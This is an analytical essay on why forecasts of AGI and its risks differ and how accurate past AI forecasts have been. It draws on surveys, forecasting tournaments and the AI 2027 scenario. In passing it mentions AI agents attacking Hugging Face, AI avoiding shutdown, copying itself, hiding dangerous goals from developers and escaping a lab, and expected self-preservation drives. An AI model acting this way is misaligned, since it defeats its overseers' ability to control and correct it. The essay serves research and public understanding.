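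| Comparison | What happened | What to expect from AGI if the comparison holds | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Factories took decades to become much more productive | Large, gradual and mostly beneficial change | Electricity can't make plans or design better electricity |
| Nuclear weapons | A few states built them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945 | Rivalry and close calls, with some success at control | Software is much easier to copy than enriched uranium |
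| A more intelligent species | Humans spread, and large mammals died out on most continents | People lose control and may die out | Mammoths didn't design humans or choose what they wanted |

The worried participants in the institute's study started from the last comparison. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction look very unlikely. Most economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues also made forecasts close to past trends. The survey may have encouraged this by displaying historical data prominently beside the questions.

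Choosing a reference class still doesn't settle the probability. No nuclear attack occurred in the 80 full years between 1945 and 2026. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for events that haven't yet happened, puts the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 82, but the chance over the following 74 years at nearly 50%.

Forecasters could also divide their confidence between comparisons. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI will resemble electricity, with no risk of extinction, and a 10% chance that it will resemble a new species, with a 50% risk. The total risk is 5%. To reach the sceptics' final figure of 0.12%, this person would have to lower the chance that AGI will resemble a new species to about 0.24%, which would take a lot of confidence about a machine that doesn't exist yet. A sceptic could reply that even if the species comparison is right, humanity's decline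 might take centuries, so most of the risk would come after 2100.

### Small disagreements that multiply

Forecasters often estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the several steps it requires, so their disagreements about each step can compound. If one person gives 20% to the first of two steps and 1% to the second, the result is 0.2%. If another gives 80% and 30%, the result is 24%, which is 120 times as high. With more steps, smaller disagreements about each one can produce a similar gap. Someone who gives 80% to each of five steps gets 33%, while someone who gives 30% to each gets 0.24%.

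The institute's participants differed mainly on how long AI will take to become far more capable than people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for them, and how well society will respond. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

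Sceptics tended to distrust arguments with many steps, because each step is another chance to be wrong. This is reasonable, but it can lead them to underestimate a risk. Forecasters should estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. For example, if AI systems had developed dangerous goals and could hide them from their developers, a poor response from society would be more likely than it seems today. There may also be more than one route to disaster. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of about 14%, so a forecaster who multiplies the steps of only one route will miss most of the risk.

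When estimates are this far apart, even the group's average depends on how it is calculated. The ordinary average of 0.2% and 24% is about 12%, while the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same at any level, is about 2%.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of an AI disaster can change the outcome by leading people to prevent it. Suppose the risk would be 20% if nobody did anything, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompted precautions that cut the risk by one point. A forecast of 20% would reduce the risk to zero, and a forecast of 1% would leave it at 19%. Only a forecast of 10% would be accurate, because it would reduce the risk to 10%.

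There is a little evidence that forecasters think this way. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the institute's study, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Investors who believe AGI is close will pay for more chips and researchers, which may bring it closer. A government that expects a rival to build AGI by 2028 has a reason to speed up its own work. This makes the AI Futures Project's early dates hard to interpret. They are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, but publishing them could encourage either a slowdown or a race.

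### The same events, judged differently

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone expected the same future. When the institute asked its participants when AI would replace humans as the main force in the world, it noted that some might not see this as bad. One reader asked whether the question covered people who defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into AIs. Someone who welcomed these outcomes could give the same date as someone who dreaded them.

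*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts by Field (2025), found similar divisions over when to build AGI. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Of the respondents, 23% wanted it built as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. A majority (57%) agreed that some current or future AIs may have welfare that people should care about. Anyone who takes that seriously has to consider the AIs' welfare when judging whether a future is good, but respondents were not asked to do this in any of the surveys of AI's impact on people.

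But differences in values may explain less than one might expect. *Why They Disagree* analyses debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast and sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. It attributes the disagreement about existential risk mainly to causal premises, such as whether a complex system's behaviour comes from its design or emerges unplanned. It finds little disagreement about moral values. However, podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and people who share a value may still weigh it differently against other goals.

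### Doubt within forecasters and disagreement between them

Forecasts can vary because each forecaster is unsure or because forecasters disagree. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another 4%, each with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 percentage point. The variance within each forecast is 1. The variance between forecasters is also 1, because each central forecast is 1 point from their average of 3%, so disagreement accounts for half of the total variance. If each economist's standard deviation were 2 points, the variance within forecasts would be 4, and disagreement would account for only a fifth of the total.

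LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), attributes 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts to each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. For example, a quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

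Economists disagreed much less about the whole economy. The table uses Karger and colleagues' breakdown of their forecasts.

| What economists forecast | Own doubt | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80% | 20% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 88% | 12% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60% | 40% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 81% | 19% |

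Economic growth has a long record that gives forecasters a similar starting point, while revenue from AI-discovered drugs has almost no record. This may explain why LEAP found more disagreement about drug revenue. Most of the uncertainty about growth comes from each economist's own doubt rather than from disagreement between economists, so a consensus would remove very little of it.

Karger and colleagues also found that differences over how fast AI will progress accounted for only about 0.3% of the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, while differences over what happens at a given pace accounted for about 16%. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had earlier concluded the opposite from published forecasts: "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

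This result depends on how much growth economists expect from rapid AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. But they expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth in 2030, so a 13-point difference in its probability changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. For people who think rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same difference would change expected growth by more than 3.5 points. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes many such people, even if Karger and colleagues are right about economists.

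The method has other limits. Each scenario combined progress in thinking with progress in robotics, so two economists assuming rapid progress could imagine different machines. Karger and colleagues doubt that this matters much, based on the economists' written explanations. They also had to exclude between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers on each question because the forecasts for the separate scenarios were inconsistent with the overall forecast.

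### Why debate changed so few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The two groups' forecasts about AI remained far apart. In the 2023 follow-up study, participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The table shows how little their forecasts changed.

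| | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% |
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years of AI progress don't explain it either. Participants searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and most of these would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, participants expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. Worried participants cared most about whether research on controlling AI would succeed, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal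 technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power.

The break-ins of 2026 are closer to the evidence sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023. They should raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe somewhat, but it isn't obvious by how much. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and a worried person puts it at 20%, and both decide that the break-ins are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If both correctly apply Bayes' rule to this evidence, the worried person moves to 43% and the sceptic to only 0.36%. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in the dangerous world.

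A theorem by Robert Aumann supports this explanation. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes it as showing that perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they had the same beliefs before seeing any evidence and each knows what the others now think. Lasting disagreement means that people started from different beliefs, are not fully rational, or don't entirely trust one another's reasoning. The institute's study is some evidence for more than one of these. Participants had different starting assumptions, but both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. This may be sensible, because a peer may have noticed something new, or it may reflect a wish to agree with friends.

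Debate doesn't change minds much more reliably in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had run studies with their scientific opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Unlike those researchers, forecasters can't run an experiment together to test their claims about the year 2100.

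The institute's participants were also unlikely to change their views much, because it had recruited them for their strong disagreement. Many of the worried participants were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or through the effective altruism movement. With only 22 people, the study can't show how an ordinary AI researcher would respond to eight weeks of argument.

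The two groups were much closer about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. Over that period, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of extinction, a halving of the population or very low wellbeing, and the median worried participant gave 40%. So the dispute is largely about whether the danger comes this century. Several sceptics also thought their own low estimates were uncomfortably high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

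### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they are unfamiliar with AI safety research. In his survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. This is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways for humans to supervise AI that is more capable than they are), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

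Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think others overstate the risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and gave more weight to safety research. The groups overlap, though. In the whole sample, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth said both.

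Unfamiliarity is probably only a small part of the explanation. The strongest correlation Field reports between knowing a safety concept and holding one of these beliefs is −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the belief. Familiarity may not be the cause, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship, and they alone could produce much of the correlation.

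Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated their beliefs before and after reading either one of three passages warning about advanced technology or a news article that didn't mention AGI. Their opinions barely changed whichever text they read. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But its result agrees with the institute's study, where the sceptics knew the arguments well and still put the risk at 0.12%.

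### Two models of the same evidence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products, and argue that people and institutions limit the speed of the last two. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about 40 years. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases.

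Forecasters who hold the opposing view expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. On this view, progress could accelerate before most of the economy has adopted even the earlier systems.

The two models give different readings of the evidence described in earlier sections:

| Evidence | If AI is a normal technology | If an intelligence explosion is coming |
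| --- | --- | --- |
| AI development at Anthropic runs about twice as fast as before | AI helps with well-specified work, and other tasks will soon limit the gain | The feedback loop has started |
| American productivity grew by only about 1% in 2025 | Adoption is slow, as it was with electricity | The loop runs inside a few companies, so national figures will show it late |
| AI solves hard mathematics problems but still makes blatant errors | Reliability takes years of practical experience | Better models will fix the errors, partly by helping to build their successors |
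| AI agents attacked Hugging Face | Ordinary engineering can prevent such failures | More capable systems will do the same and be harder to stop |

The economists mostly reason as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Karger and colleagues compared their sample with LEAP panellists surveyed in February 2026, who gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made very similar economic forecasts. The two samples contain different people, but the comparison suggests that evidence of faster AI progress won't change forecasts of its economic effects much as long as forecasters expect slow adoption.

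Forecasts differ mainly over how much AGI's impact depends on adoption. Product development and adoption are weak links, as described earlier, so faster research alone won't quickly transform hospitals, schools or factories. This argument is much weaker for AI research itself, because a company can use its own AI to build better AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Some dangers, such as an AI agent escaping from a laboratory, don't depend on wide adoption either.

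Both models could therefore be partly right, with very fast progress inside AI companies and slow change outside them. The best evidence of whether an explosion is under way would come from inside the companies. If each new generation of AI sped up research by more than the last without a matching increase in computing power, Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be hard to defend. If the speed-up stayed near twofold even as AI did more and more of the work, an explosion would look much less likely. Outsiders can't yet check this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

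## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hard mathematics and coding, and how much revenue it would generate. Forecasts that AI would have small effects on economic output and employment have been right so far. These underestimates are a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than most survey respondents do, but they give little indication of whether AGI would be good for humanity.

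### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of an 80% chance of rain:

- If it rains, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it stays dry, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25, and lower scores are better. The score rewards honesty, because a person who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect to average 0.16 by forecasting 80% and 0.20 by forecasting 100%.

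Counting correct predictions is simpler but less informative. By its own grading, the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, got 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. It's hard to know whether that is a good record, since forecasters can get more right by choosing safer predictions.

### Mathematics, coding and other tests

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 specialists and superforecasters 172 questions, and 38 of these had answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports how likely the two groups thought the AI results that actually occurred:

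| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't just pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

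Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, though it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

LEAP's panellists have made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on a coding test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That is a large miss, but the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. One reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved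 three different problems, although no single model had solved more than one.

A group that expected fast progress did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people recruited mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

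| Test | Best score when the survey began | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

People in this survey who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it earlier, so the survey is not evidence that people who expect AGI soon are better forecasters.

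### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the broadest recent comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

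Todd also scores his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but he reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026. By his count, three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave and two were much too slow. He isn't a neutral judge, because he chose which forecasts to discuss and has long argued that AGI could come soon.

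Only some of his figures closely match other sources. His 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's figure. He says most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026 and that it did so in April, which is close to the May figure given earlier. But he puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 at 53%, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 33%. Both are far above the experts' 14%.

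The largest surprise was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though full verification could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year.

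A 5% event should happen one time in 20, so a single miss like this proves little. It is more worrying that most of the misses were in the same direction, though they may have a single cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

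Experts have sometimes predicted the pace of AI progress well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 2016 survey of AI researchers after six years and judged their overall forecast "just right". A forecaster who now moves every date earlier because recent forecasts were too late could predict milestones too early if progress slows.

### Money, jobs and public opinion

Forecasters had more trouble predicting revenue than test scores. The 421 people surveyed expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure, doubling or tripling each year, as many respondents assumed, would have produced at most $19.2 billion. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and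 Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd says the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The same 421 people overestimated public concern. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high" that year, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

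Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and they were right. They deserve limited credit for this, because predicting no change is usually safe over a year or two. AI revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP, so it could grow enormously before it affected national statistics. If it tripled every year, however, it would reach about 9% of GDP after three years. Unless revenue growth slows sharply, forecasts of small economic effects will start to fail.

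### How "AI 2027" has done

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI automating all coding in 2027 and reaching superintelligence within about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, graded the predictions due by the end of 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. In July they raised the figure to around 75%.

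Some of the scenario's predictions were close, such as $18 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion. Others missed badly. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the events the scenario described were on schedule, including the arrival of impressive but unreliable AI agents.

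The 65% depends on how the results are combined. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%. METR's time horizon progressed at 1.04 times the pace of the intended forecast but 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported these problems and published their grades, which makes their self-assessment more credible. Still, an outside grader might grade the descriptions more harshly, since they leave more room for interpretation.

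The scenario has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred, but it has been closer to events than most mainstream forecasts. Its creators have also changed their forecasts considerably. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November, both expected a superhuman AI researcher, which should be harder to build, in 2027. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but changes this large in nine months suggest that the latest date could move again.

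### Failed predictions on both sides

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker of prominent predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and marked four as missed. All four were too optimistic about AI's progress:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
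- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The tracker picks the loudest claims, which are probably more extreme than most, so its 20% success rate can't be compared with a survey's.

Sceptics have made the opposite mistake of expecting too little progress. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist of finding further progress implausible at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019. That is an opponent's account, and Pinker's main argument is that AI might not be very dangerous, which improvements in AI models don't disprove.

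### What a good record can't tell us

One aim of the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well have distinctive views about humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk. Readers therefore can't choose between a 0.1% and a 20% risk of catastrophe just by following the people whose forecasts about mathematics tests were accurate.

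The fact that forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities also doesn't show whether AI will be good or bad for people. An AI that solves hard problems sooner could bring both cures and biological weapons sooner. If people have less time to prepare, the dangers may grow faster than the benefits, but that depends on how governments and companies respond, which test scores don't measure.

Forecasts of extinction are also hard to test against outcomes. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives, the second person gets the better Brier score, but survival is only weak evidence for their estimate. It is 1.11 times as likely on the second estimate as on the first (0.999 divided by 0.9), so someone who found the two equally credible beforehand should end up only 53% confident in the lower one. If humanity dies out, the first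 person will have been closer, but nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

### Questions that could teach us more

Conditional forecasts make it hard to separate cause from correlation, and most of them will never be scored. LEAP includes questions that assume slow progress and others that assume rapid progress, and at most one of those scenarios will happen. Forecasters could better isolate causes by holding other conditions fixed, such as whether there is a war or a recession. But ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel.

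Early indicators let us test forecasts sooner. One of the tournament's unresolved questions is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%, so if he does, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one. The question is useful because the groups disagree about it, but it only concerns when AGI arrives. An indicator of whether AGI is good would have to be something like deaths from AI-assisted attacks or the incomes of displaced workers. Epoch AI recommends collecting more real-world data of this kind.

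Some important questions have no objective answer, so LEAP asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will say later. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) quotes the question about progress, in which panellists predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities and later corrected this.

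An example shows why the original report was misleading. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The share she should expect to choose "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Reporting that 26% as the probability of rapid progress would overstate her estimate of 20%. Respondents may also have misread the question as asking for a probability, which rewording the report can't fix.

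A better survey would ask people for their own probability, which would show what they believe, and separately for a prediction of the panel's later verdict, which could be scored. This might work even for a question as vague as whether AI has made the world better, though a panel in 2046 would still have to guess what the world would have been like without AI.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI may soon help to answer such questions. In October 2025, superforecasters still beat the best model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of predictions about real-world events. The model had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. They mention that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected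 it to take one or two.

Cowen looks closer to the truth. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was no longer distinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

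Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison sets improving machines against people who answered different questions two years ago. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Another reason for caution is that on some questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that no human or AI forecaster on ForecastBench had reliably beaten that price, so anyone could have done about as well by copying it.

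Live competitions avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Professional forecasters outscored bots in each quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026, AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants. Together with the ForecastBench results, the Cup result is good evidence that AI now rivals top humans on ordinary questions about the next few months.

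### Why that skill may not carry over

Developers can improve AI forecasting systems by testing them on past events. They give a system only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with the outcome, change its instructions and run it again. This works for elections and share prices because there are thousands of past cases to test on, but there are no past cases of AGI.

Forecasters also become less accurate as they look further ahead. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. That is a lead of eight months, but questions about AGI's effects cover decades.

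A forecast for 2040 has to include a guess about AI progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, explaining that this would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If AGI arrived in 2032, the 7% could be far too low. Yet both human and AI forecasters have done worst at predicting AI progress.

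According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters. An AI could work through all 1,024 combinations of conditions, which would be too many for a panel, but its answers will be wrong if it misunderstands how the conditions interact.

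The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations, to measure how well AI handles cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay the game from that point many times to see what difference it makes. If an AI predicted those differences well, its forecasts of AGI's effects would be more credible, although a game's rules stay the same and AGI might change how the real world works.
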